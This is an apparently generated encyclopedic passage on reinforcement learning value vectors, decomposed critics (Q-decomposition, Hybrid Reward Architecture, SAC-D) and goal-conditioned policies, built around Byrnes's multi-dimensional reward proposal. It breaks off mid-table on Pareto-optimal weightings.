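# Value vectors and multi-goal policies in reinforcement learning

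## Rewards, values and policies in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. Over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play chess and Go and to control robots.

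The reward is one number, but designers often build it out of several parts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook of the field, describes a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. The arm receives +1 for each object it places and, on every time step, a small penalty that depends on how jerky its motion is. These two reward components measure different things, task completion and smoothness, but ordinarily the designer adds them up and the agent learns from the total alone. A designer could also keep them separate inside the agent, and there is more than one place to do so.

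*Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (Steven Byrnes, January 2021) proposed that an agent receive each reward component separately and learn a separate prediction for each, while the procedure that trains its behaviour would not change. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a human's.) Byrnes expected this to make an agent's choices easier to explain and its aims quicker to alter, with little extra computation. He marked the post as brainstorming.

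### Reward, return, policy and value

An agent that cared only about its next reward would do badly at most tasks. The robot arm would never reach for an object, since reaching earns nothing and costs a little in jerkiness. What the agent tries to maximize is therefore the return, the total of all future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, the discounted return from time t is

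Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of +1 that arrives on the third step from now adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As long as γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within bounds, the sum is finite even for an agent that never stops: a constant reward of +1 gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The return also has a property on which much of the field depends. Today's return equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step, or Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁.

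A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is a function π(a|s) that gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern systems, it is usually a neural network.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a stated policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, π]

Here E means the average over everything that chance might bring. The action value asks about one particular move. It is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

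Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, π]

Both definitions depend on the policy, so a state has a value only under a particular policy. A position with the gripper poised above an object is worth much more under a policy that grasps reliably than under one that drops things. The true values are unknown in any realistic task, so the agent has to learn estimates of them and store those instead.

### Learning values from experience

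The obvious way to learn a value is to wait until the task is over, add up the rewards and move the estimate towards the total. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After a single step the agent has one real reward in hand and a fresh estimate for the state it has reached, and together these make a better guess than the old one. The update is

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and α (alpha) is a step size that sets how far the estimate moves.

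Suppose each movement of the robot arm counts as one time step, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The arm is holding an object, and the estimated value of this state is 4.0. It puts the object down with a slight jolt, earning +1 for the placement and −0.2 for the jolt, a reward of 0.8. The estimated value of the new state is 4.5. The improved guess for the old state is then 0.8 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.85, so the TD error is 4.85 − 4.0 = 0.85. The estimate for the old state rises by 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085, to 4.085.

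Sutton (1988) introduced temporal-difference learning in its general form and illustrated it with a forecaster predicting Saturday's weather. A conventional learner has to store the week's predictions and correct them all on Saturday. A temporal-difference learner corrects Monday's prediction on Tuesday, using Tuesday's prediction. Sutton claimed that this is easier to compute and tends to make better use of experience.

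The two methods can change an estimate by considerably different amounts after the same event. In *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the textbook, a commuter leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes, gets stuck behind a slow truck, and takes 23. Learning from the final outcome, with a step size of one half, raises the 15-minute estimate by four minutes. Ten minutes after the exit, the driver expected the trip to take ten more, so the temporal-difference target was 20 minutes, and the same step size raises the estimate by only two and a half. The rest of the delay first corrects the estimates for later points on the road, and affects the estimate at the highway exit on later trips. Information about rewards therefore moves backwards through the estimates, one step at a time in the simplest version.

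### Whose behaviour the values describe

Every value depends on a policy, so a learning method must specify which policy it is evaluating. On-policy learning evaluates the policy the agent is following, while off-policy learning evaluates a target policy using experience generated by a different behaviour policy.

Sutton and Barto show the difference on a small grid where the agent must walk from a start to a goal along the edge of a cliff. Each move costs 1, and a fall costs 100 and sends the agent back to the start. In order to explore, the agent picks a random move one time in ten. An on-policy method called Sarsa updates its action values using the move that the agent really makes next, random ones included. Its values therefore register the danger of the edge, and the agent learns a longer path farther from the cliff. The off-policy method Q-learning uses the best next move instead,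 whatever the agent goes on to do:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

where S′ is the next state. Its values describe the shortest path, right along the edge, which is indeed the best one for an agent that never makes a random move. This agent does make them, so it sometimes falls, and during training it collects less reward than Sarsa. If the designer gradually reduced the random moves, both methods would converge on the optimal path.

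Off-policy learning lets an agent learn about one policy, the target policy, while following another, the behaviour policy. Sutton and Barto estimated the value of a blackjack hand under a strategy of taking cards until the total is 20 or 21, using only games in which the player took or refused each card at random. After 1,000 games, the estimates were close to the true value of about −0.277. The behaviour policy must at least sometimes take every action that the target policy might take, because otherwise the agent has no data on the missing actions. The agent must also correct for the difference between the two policies, commonly by giving more weight to runs that the target policy would have been more likely to produce. These weights can become very large. In one example with a single state and two actions, the simplest form of the correction had still not converged to the correct value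 after millions of runs.

### Actor and critic

Some agents, such as Q-learning agents, have no separate policy and simply choose the action with the highest value. An actor-critic agent learns both a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate for the current policy, called the critic. The actor chooses actions, and the critic is used to evaluate their results.

One TD error trains both. When the robot arm put down its object, the critic's error was +0.85, meaning that things went better than it had predicted. The critic raises its estimate for the earlier state, as above. The actor adjusts its own parameters so that, in that state, the movement it has just made becomes more probable. Had the error been −0.85, the movement would have become less probable. In the notation of Sutton and Barto, with δ (delta) for the TD error and θ (theta) for the actor's parameters, the actor's update is,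 leaving out discounting,

θ ← θ + αδ∇ln π(A|S, θ)

The term after δ is the direction of parameter change that makes action A more likely. δ determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The error works better here than the raw reward because it accounts for what is normal in the situation. A reward of 0.8 is poor in a state where the arm usually does better, but good in one where it usually drops things.

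### The two jobs of reward

Reward thus affects an agent's behaviour in two ways, and Byrnes based his proposal on the distinction between them. First, when an agent compares several options before acting, it chooses between them using the values it has learned from reward. Second, reward trains the part of the agent that proposes those options. There are usually far too many possible actions or plans to compare them all, so this part has to produce a short list, and it learns to leave out most unpromising options. Byrnes borrowed the phrase "babble and prune" for this process, in which one part suggests options and the other eliminates the worse ones.

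His example from machine learning was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's neural network as a shared body of 20 layers that processes the board position, followed by two output sections, or heads. The value head gives a single number, the expected result of the game. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, out of the 4,672 that the chess encoding allows.

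A search procedure then uses both the policy and value heads. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report that AlphaZero plays out 800 short simulated continuations before each move during training. At each step of a simulation, it favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head, a high average value so far, and few previous visits. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the time, AlphaZero did not lose once, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which concentrates the search on promising lines.

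Byrnes matched the comparing job with the value head and the proposing job with the policy head, adding "if I understand correctly". The match is fair, but the two heads learn from reward differently. The value head learns directly from the result of the game, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The policy head learns to imitate the search. For example, if 600 of the 800 simulations started with a certain knight move, the head's target for that move is 0.75. So the result of the game affects the proposals only through the search and the layers the two heads share. In the actor-critic agent, the TD error adjusts the actor with no search in between. The AlphaZero arrangement is still in use, for instance in *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025).

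### Why both jobs seem to need one number

Sutton and Barto remark that states and actions in reinforcement learning are often lists of numbers, whereas rewards are always single numbers. Their reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. Byrnes gave a more mechanical reason for each of the two jobs.

Suppose the robot arm can make a fast movement, with an expected return of 6 from placements and −2 from jerkiness, or a slow one, with 5 and −0.5. The fast movement is better on placements and the slow one on smoothness, so neither is better overall without some way to weigh the two. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) explains that vectors of values give only a partial ordering, and that an agent needs further information about how to prioritize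 the objectives to choose among them. The survey represents these priorities with a scalarization function, a rule that turns each vector into one number. If the rule adds the two components with equal weights, the slow movement scores higher, by 4.5 to 4. If jerkiness counts half as much, the fast one does, by 5 to 4.75.

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that comparison requires a ranking, which need not come from a number. Byrnes agreed, but replied that he could think of no practical scheme that differed fundamentally from using a single number.

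The proposer is a little different because it already outputs a single quantity for each option, the probability of choosing that action, which training can only raise or lower. In the example of the arm, where the TD error was 0.85, the critic could have kept the components separate. The placement part of its estimate might have risen from 5.0 to 5.5 between the two states while the jerkiness part stayed at −1.0. The error for placements would then be 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 − 5.0 = +0.95, and the error for jerkiness would be −0.2 − 0.9 + 1.0 = −0.10. Training on the placement error alone would make the movement more likely, while training on the jerkiness error alone would make it less likely. The actor can make only one change, so the two errors have to be combined, and adding them gives the ordinary agent's error of 0.85.

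The critic can hold a value vector, with one estimate for each reward component, all for the same policy. The agent then adds up the entries when it compares options or trains the actor. Alternatively, the policy itself can vary with the goals, so that the arm learns one way of moving when speed matters and another when smoothness matters, and a person chooses between them or sets the weights. Byrnes proposed the value vector but kept a single policy, expecting that a policy for each goal would multiply the training required and add little safety.

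## One policy with a value estimate for each reward component

Each entry in a value vector is an ordinary action value for the shared policy, except that it counts the rewards of only one component:

Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Gᵢ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, π]

Here Gᵢ is the discounted return from component i alone. With m components, the agent estimates m values for each state and action, whereas an ordinary agent estimates one.

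Suppose a delivery robot's reward has two components, parcels and tips. In the morning it drives to district A or district B. In B it delivers 5 parcels and earns 5 in tips. In A it chooses between route a1, with 2 parcels and 6 in tips, and route a2, with 9 parcels and −2 in tips, because complaints count against it there. Outcomes are deterministic, γ is 1 and both components have a weight of 1. B is worth 10 in total, a1 is worth 8 and a2 is worth 7, so the best policy is to drive to B, and to take a1 if the robot is in A. Under this policy the value vector is (5, 5) for driving to B and (2, 6) for driving to A. A's vector does not include the 9 parcels on route a2 because the robot would not take that route under this policy.

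### Why the entries add up to the ordinary value

The total reward on each step is a weighted sum of the components, w₁r₁ + … + wₘrₘ. The return adds up these totals over time. Since the order of addition does not matter, one can just as well add up each component over time and combine the results afterwards, so G = w₁G₁ + … + wₘGₘ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, a rule known as linearity of expectation, which holds even when the components depend on one another. It follows that

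Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a, π] = Σᵢ wᵢE[Gᵢ | s, a, π] = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

The weighted sum of the entries is therefore the ordinary action value for the same policy. In the example, the entries for A add up to 8 and those for B to 10.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) proved this result in an appendix to *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* and built a family of agents on it. The proof requires the total to be a weighted sum of the components. Each component can be any function of the state and action, such as a penalty that grows with the square of the robot's speed, but the proof doesn't cover a total that multiplies components together, such as parcels times tips. The components must also share one discount rate, and every average must be taken under the same policy. Because the weights stay outside the averages, a designer can evaluate the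 current policy under other weights without retraining the critic.

Temporal-difference learning carries over entry by entry. After the agent takes action A in state S, receives the component rewards r₁ to rₘ and reaches state S′, it updates every entry:

Qᵢ(S, A) ← Qᵢ(S, A) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(S′, A′) − Qᵢ(S, A)], for i = 1, …, m

A′ is the next action under the shared policy and is the same in all m lines. Multiplying each line by its weight and adding the lines up gives the ordinary update for the total. An agent that keeps its values in a table, with a separate cell for every state and action, will therefore make the same choices with or without a value vector, given the same starting values and the same experience. Byrnes was referring to this equivalence when he wrote in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* that his scheme would not change the system's outward behaviour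 at all. In a neural network, however, the entries share most of their parameters, so training one also shifts the others, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to match the ordinary one.

### Why every entry has to assume the same policy

Suppose the robot has already learned correct vectors for the two routes in A and now updates its estimate for driving to A. The drive itself earns no reward. The shared policy takes a1 next, because 2 + 6 is more than 9 − 2, so the target for the update is (2, 6).

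Now suppose that each entry is updated using the next action that is best for its own component, as in Q-learning on that component alone. The parcel entry uses the 9 from a2, and the tip entry uses the 6 from a1. The target becomes (9, 6), which sums to 15. This is more than B's 10, so the robot drives to A, where it compares the totals of the two routes, takes a1 and gets 8. Further training does not correct the mistake. An agent that pursued only parcels could get 9 in A, and an agent that pursued only tips could get 6, but no single route offers both.

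*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) described the general case. Each reward component has its own subagent, which learns action values from that component. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. The agent as a whole reaches a globally optimal policy if the subagents learn with Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if they learn with Q-learning. Sarsa updates use the next action the arbitrator chose, so all the subagents evaluate the same policy. With Q-learning, each subagent learns values that assume future actions will be chosen to maximise its own component alone.

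Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to the order of two operations. An ordinary agent adds up the components for each action and then takes the maximum over actions, whereas separate Q-learners take a maximum for each component and the arbitrator adds up the maxima. The sum of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, and it is larger wherever the components favour different actions, so the agent overrates those states.

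This can keep an agent from doing anything useful. In one example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can achieve one goal, achieve another, or wait, and the episode ends as soon as it achieves either. If each goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, achieving a goal now has a total value of 1. Waiting delays each goal by a step, so each component's value estimate for waiting is 0.9, for a total of 1.8. The agent waits, finds itself in the same state and waits again. Laroche and colleagues called such a state an attractor. In a second example, there are three fruits around the agent, and each useful move brings it closer to one fruit and farther from the other two. If γ is above 0.5, the agent walks into a wall forever.

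Laroche and colleagues compared three policies that each component could assume the agent would follow in future: the component's own best policy, a policy that moves at random, and the arbitrator's policy. They tested these in a maze game with +1 for every fruit and −10 for contact with either of two randomly moving ghosts. When the components assumed their own best policy, the agent got stuck in attractors if γ was high. With a low γ it scored well, but became very unstable once they added some noise. Assuming random moves never produced attractors, but the agent failed to collect fruit efficiently near the ghosts, because random moves near a ghost often lead to contact. When the components assumed the arbitrator's policy, the agent scored highly and coped with the noise. For this version, they also showed that the values converge to those of the optimal policy, provided that every component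 can observe the full state.

An agent can learn its value vector from old or exploratory data, provided that the update uses the next action of the shared policy, so off-policy learning is not in itself the problem with separate Q-learners. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contains a proof of this kind for agents that rank their subtasks by priority. Its off-policy update evaluates each subtask under the policy that controls the whole agent, rather than the policy that would suit the subtask best. The delivery robot only needs to choose a1 by its total and use that choice in both the parcel line and the tip line.

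### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave up optimality on purpose, in return for values that are easier to learn. They reasoned that a single component often depends on only a small part of the state. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the player's total future score depends on every pellet, fruit and ghost in the maze, but the value of one pellet depends mainly on where the player is. They put the number of possible states of the whole game at around 10⁷⁷, and at around 1,000 for the problem of reaching one particular location.

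In the basic design, a network has one output head for each component, and each head is trained by Q-learning on its own reward. The agent adds up the heads' values and takes the action with the highest sum, as in Q-decomposition. van Seijen and colleagues acknowledged that the result is generally not optimal. They also tried a version in which every head predicts the rewards an agent would collect by moving at random. Because the heads now share a policy, the sum is exact, but it is the value of moving at random, which is not a useful policy. The sum can still be a good guide for choosing actions, since random moves usually reach a nearby fruit sooner than a distant one.

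They first tested both versions on a small grid with fruit in 5 of 10 possible places and one head for each place. They compared them with a deep Q-network, which used an identical network but learned a single value for each action. The agent with separate heads learned clearly better, and its random-policy version did best. The Ms. Pac-Man agent also used random-policy values, so its success is not evidence that maximizing each component separately is harmless.

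In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent scored 25,304 points from the normal start of the game, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. From random starting points taken from human games, it scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 for the human and 2,251 for the earlier program. A3C, a standard actor-critic agent given similarly prepared images, scored 2,423 from the normal start and 589 from the random ones, even though it trained on 800 million frames and the new agent on about 150 million.

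Much of this depended on knowledge that van Seijen and colleagues supplied by hand. They extracted the position of each type of object from the screen and gave each object its own reward. The agent built up nearly 1,800 value functions, each for reaching one location and small enough to store in a table without a neural network. The A3C scores show that preparing the images was not enough by itself, but few tasks split so neatly into separate objects.

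Simply adding the values also caused a problem. The score rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because the ghost values outweighed those of the last few pellets and the agent could no longer finish a level. Van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the combined point values to lie between 0 and 1 and reduced the weight of a ghost from −1,000 to −10. This worked, but the totals the agent compared were no longer predictions of its future score. In a further experiment, the agent reached 999,990 points, the most the game can display, by replaying memorized sequences of moves. This succeeded because the game always began in the same way.

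### SAC-D: a value vector in an actor-critic agent

Ms. Pac-Man has nine joystick actions, so the agent can add up the component values for each one and compare the totals. A robot joint can apply any force within a range, so the agent can't compare every action this way. The usual solution for such tasks is an actor that proposes the action. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes one extension of the Hybrid Reward Architecture to such tasks, the Hybrid and Dynamic Policy Gradient, which also changes the component weights during learning.

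MacGlashan and colleagues described a method that works with a wide range of actor-critic algorithms. The designer gives the critic m outputs, one for each reward component. Each output learns by the algorithm's usual rule, but from its own component instead of the total reward. The agent adds up the outputs to train the actor as usual. Byrnes had proposed essentially the same method the year before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it on a widely used algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) and named the result SAC-D.

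SAC has two features that complicate the recipe. It rewards the actor for keeping its choices somewhat random, to keep it from settling on one way of acting too early. It also trains two copies of the critic and uses the lower of their estimates. This counteracts the actor's tendency to learn to favour actions that the critic overrates, which arises because the actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

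A training step in SAC-D starts with a stored experience: a state s, an action a, the component rewards r₁ to rₘ and the next state s′. The agent draws a next action a′ from its current policy. It then adds one more component to the list, the bonus for randomness:

rₘ₊₁ = −α ln π(a′|s′)

where α is now the size of the bonus. The less probable the action, the larger the bonus, and because it is a component like any other, the critic needs m + 1 outputs.

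Next comes the choice between the two critics. The obvious method is to take the lower estimate separately for each component, which is what the first version, SAC-D-Naive, did. Suppose one critic predicts (5, 5) for parcels and tips and the other predicts (7, 2). Their totals are 10 and 9. The separate minimums are 5 and 2, which make 7, less than either critic predicted. Repeated over many updates, this makes the values too low. SAC-D compares the totals and takes the whole vector from the critic with the lower one, in this case (7, 2). Each output then learns from the target

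yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

with every Qᵢ taken from that critic. All the targets use the same a′ from the current policy, so the entries describe one policy although the data are old. The actor trains on the weighted sum of the outputs, just as it would train on the single output of SAC.

The last modification changes how training updates the parameters that the outputs share. Each component's error pushes these parameters in its own direction, and a component with very large errors can dominate the update. Ordinary training averages the directions. MacGlashan and colleagues instead used conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which other researchers had designed for agents that learn several tasks. At every step, CAGrad solves a small optimization problem to weight the directions so that the component that would gain least from the step gains as much as possible. In practice, components with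 large errors tended to receive small weights. These weights affect only how the critic learns and don't change the reward weights, which define what the agent pursues.

### The benchmark over eight environments

The benchmark covered eight simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs with and without obstacles, and moving forward with five other bodies, including an ant and a humanoid. Each task's reward was already a sum of two to nine components, so MacGlashan and colleagues only had to make the components visible to the agent. They used the published SAC settings throughout and ran ten trials per task.

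SAC-D-Naive did significantly worse than SAC overall. SAC-D, which corrects the choice of critic, did about as well as SAC or slightly worse on most tasks, but much worse on the ant task. With CAGrad added, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC overall, although its scores varied more, and it did significantly better on the obstacle course. This last advantage persisted when MacGlashan and colleagues reran the comparison with exactly one training step per simulation step, to rule out an effect of computing speed. They made no claim about when to expect such a gain, since they had aimed only to match SAC.

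The failure on the ant shows how splitting the value estimate can make learning harder. The ant rarely falls in a way that ends the episode, so the stored data contain few such endings. When one occurs, all future rewards stop at once, and every component's prediction is suddenly far off. MacGlashan and colleagues suggested that this affects SAC less because it predicts only the total, in which the energy penalties the ant avoids partly offset the progress it loses. SAC-D has to correct both errors in full. When the researchers changed the simulation so that episodes never ended early, the two methods performed about equally well.

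### What the extra outputs cost

Byrnes guessed that a value vector would take "like a few percent" more compute than a single value. He argued that having twenty outputs instead of one adds little to a network in which most connections are in earlier layers. He also expected the predictions to become more accurate, if anything, because the split gives the network some information about how the reward is put together.

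The benchmark supports his point about network size. The critics had two hidden layers of 256 units, with 65,536 connections between them, and each extra output adds 256. The obstacle course has four components plus the randomness bonus, so its critic needs four more outputs than a SAC critic. These add 1,024 connections, an increase of less than 2 percent.

Training slowed down by more than that. On the obstacle course, MacGlashan and colleagues measured an average of 174 training steps per second for SAC, 142 for SAC-D and 26 for SAC-D with CAGrad. At these rates, a million steps take 1.6 hours, 2 hours and 10.7 hours. Plain SAC-D ran 18 percent slower than SAC, and SAC-D with CAGrad, which performed best, ran 85 percent slower than SAC.

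These figures probably overstate the slowdown for large systems. A training step in SAC took about six milliseconds, and in a network that small, handling extra outputs can take a noticeable share of the time. In a network with millions of times as many connections, twenty outputs would add very little. MacGlashan and colleagues also ran CAGrad with a general-purpose optimization routine and pointed out that a more efficient one might exist. Byrnes's figure of a few percent is plausible for a large network that doesn't need CAGrad, but the benchmark included no such network and no task with as many as twenty components.

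On accuracy, the obstacle course results fit Byrnes's expectation that the split would help, but the ant results contradict it. SAC-D-Naive's worse performance is a separate matter, because its designers had kept a rule that no longer suited its purpose. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024) gives Byrnes's view a little support. One variant of its learning method used separate reward components to solve a typical hard problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward.

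### Critics with several outputs since 2025

More recent work has mostly adopted such critics to improve learning. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd et al., 2025) added one value head per reward component to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for training robots in simulation. PPO trains its actor on advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. With separate heads, each component has its own advantage, and these add up to the usual one.

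PPO programs commonly rescale advantages to a standard size. Munn and colleagues divided the advantages for all the reward components by one common number, which preserves their proportions. Rescaling each component separately would have made a trivial penalty count as much as the main task.

Besides using a value vector, Munn and colleagues changed how the actor is trained. Their method computes a separate change to the actor's parameters for each reward component. When the change for a penalty, such as one on joint force, conflicts with the change for the task, the method removes the conflicting part of the penalty's change and leaves the task's change intact. Across 13 simulated robot tasks, this improved on PPO by 4.6 percent on average, with larger gains where the components conflicted more. They reported no significant computational overhead. However, these results do not isolate the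 contribution of the extra value heads. Because the method protects the task from the penalties, it also departs from the trade-off expressed by the designer's weights, whereas in Byrnes's proposal the actor still learns from the plain total.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a comparison that better isolates the effect of separate heads. The experiment trained image generators on three automatic scores at once. One critic had a small separate head for each score, and the other had a single head for all three. The separate heads gave better results on every score. The paper attributes this to less interference between the objectives and to the different scales of the scores. The single head was apparently not easier to learn here, which fits what Byrnes had expected of the split.

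*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) presents a system with one actor for the arm and another for the gripper. Both learn from a shared critic with two heads, one for the task and one for the grasp, and each actor optimizes a weighted combination of the two. The argument for the split is that each head has a simpler quantity to predict and picks up less irrelevant noise, which matters on physical robots because their sensors are noisy. Van Seijen and colleagues made the same argument for Ms. Pac-Man on a much larger scale.

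Other designs have one value for each subgoal of a longer task. *VaDar* (2026) includes a critic with one output per subgoal on a shared network, so features that help predict one subgoal can be used for the others. A fixed set of outputs does not suit a robot that receives a list of goals of unpredictable length, so *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) makes the goal an input. A single estimator evaluates one goal at a time, and the agent adds up the results over the list. The estimator also takes as input the goal that the policy is currently pursuing, so it can predict how much reward for reaching one place the agent will collect on its way to another. The parcel entry of the delivery robot's vector is this kind of prediction when the policy also pursues tips.

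## Policies trained to pursue many goals

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot decides that only parcels count today. The best plan is now to drive to district A and take route a2, which delivers 9 parcels. But the robot's value vector for driving to A still lists 2 parcels, because it is the value of a policy that takes a1. If the robot used that vector, it would drive to B and deliver 5. To find the better plan, it would need information about policies other than its own.

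A multi-goal policy is a policy, or a set of policies, that designers train to pursue different goals on request. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), takes a goal g, such as a place to reach or an object to collect, as an extra input. Designers can also handle different weights on the reward components, either by training one policy that takes the weights as an input or by storing a separate policy for each range of weights.

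### Values that take the goal as an input

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) builds on Horde, an earlier system that learned a separate value function for each of many goals from one stream of experience. Unless these functions share parameters, nothing the system learns about one goal helps with the others. The values for two neighbouring destinations are usually similar, just as the values of two neighbouring states are. Schaul and colleagues therefore trained a single network, V(s, g), to estimate how well an agent in state s can achieve goal g.

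Each goal has its own reward function. In the simplest case, the agent earns 1 for entering the goal state and 0 otherwise, and the count of future rewards stops there. To learn from experience, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored transition at random: a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. It picks a goal g at random, whether or not it was pursuing g at the time.
3. It works out the reward r_g that this transition earns under g.
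4. It updates its estimate for that goal alone:

Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + α[r_g + γ_g maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g)]

This is the Q-learning update with g added throughout. γ_g is the usual discount rate, except that it drops to 0 when the agent reaches the goal. Since Q-learning is off-policy, the agent can learn about every place it passes while walking towards another.

Schaul and colleagues found that this procedure easily becomes unstable, because the network generalizes over goals while learning from its own estimates. They also tried a two-stage method. The first stage takes a table of known values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and finds a short list of numbers for each row and each column. Multiplying the matching entries of a row's list and a column's list, then adding the products, gives roughly the value in that cell. In the second stage, one network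 learns to produce the list for a state and another learns to produce the list for a goal. In a small grid world, this was about ten times faster than training everything together.

The networks could handle some goals they had not been trained on. In a maze of four rooms, Schaul and colleagues trained one network only on goals in three of the rooms, then tested it on goals in the fourth. It scored 24 percent, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100. Results were much better when the new goals lay among the trained ones. In another grid world, a network already trained on some goals reached good performance on new ones after 1,000 further samples, whereas an untrained network needed 100,000.

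### One number per goal, and a different policy behind each

For the delivery robot, the two goals could be to deliver as many parcels as possible and to earn as much in tips as possible. The value of being in A is 9 for the parcel goal and 6 for the tip goal, the same two numbers that the robot with separate Q-learners wrongly added up. A goal-conditioned agent doesn't add them. Each number is the correct value for how much the robot could get if it pursued only that goal.

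Each number in the pair (9, 6) assumes a different route, so the pair is not a value vector, although it looks like one. It doesn't include the effect of pursuing one goal on the other. A value vector for the parcel policy would be (9, −2), which shows that the robot with 9 parcels ends up with −2 in tips. A commenter on *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* made a similar distinction, saying that work on universal value functions is mostly about learning policies for different goals and is therefore less relevant to Byrnes's proposal.

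### Learning from failed attempts

A goal-conditioned agent often fails, especially early in training. If it gets a reward only for reaching the goal, a failed attempt gives it almost nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of switches, each on or off. The agent flips one switch at a time and has to reach a randomly chosen pattern. It gets a reward of −1 for every step until the pattern is right. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts out flipping switches at random will practically never succeed.

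Their solution was to pretend afterwards that the agent had been aiming for the pattern it ended up with. The method works as follows:

1. The agent receives a goal g and acts on it until the episode ends.
2. It stores every transition together with g and the reward earned under g.
3. It chooses another goal g′ from among the states it actually reached, such as the last one.
4. It stores the same transitions again, this time with g′ as the goal and with the rewards recalculated. This second copy is a record of a successful attempt.
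5. It trains on a random sample from both kinds of record.

The relabelling is valid because a goal affects which actions the agent picks, but not how the world responds to them. It requires an off-policy algorithm, since the agent learns about g′ from actions it chose while pursuing g. It also requires a way to identify which goal any given state satisfies. A deep Q-network solved the puzzle for up to 50 switches with relabelling, compared with 13 without it.

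Andrychowicz and colleagues then simulated a robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. A standard actor-critic algorithm solved none of the three tasks by itself and nearly mastered all of them with relabelling. Relabelling worked best with four or eight substitute goals per transition, all reached by the agent later in the same episode. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise added to its observations.

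They also repeated the simulated tasks with a single fixed goal. Relabelling helped there too, but the agent learned faster when the goal varied between episodes, so they recommended training on multiple goals even if only one matters. This is some evidence against the view that extra goals only add to the training an agent needs. However, the goals were all positions for the same object, and learning to move it to one place is good practice for moving it to another.

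Relabelling is now the usual method for tasks with a yes-or-no reward, and more recent methods such as *GCHR* (2025) build on it.

### Weights and the convex coverage set

An agent either reaches or misses a goal such as a target position, whereas weights on reward components express a trade-off between those components. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but the agent doesn't need a different policy for each.

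One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy's expected outcome dominates its own, and the outcomes of all such policies make up the Pareto front. The delivery robot has three plans, with outcomes of (5, 5), (2, 6) and (9, −2) in parcels and tips. None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal.

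Being Pareto-optimal does not guarantee that any weights will select a plan. Take three plans with outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Again, none dominates another. Now give the first component a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. The totals are:

| Weight on the first component | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| w = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
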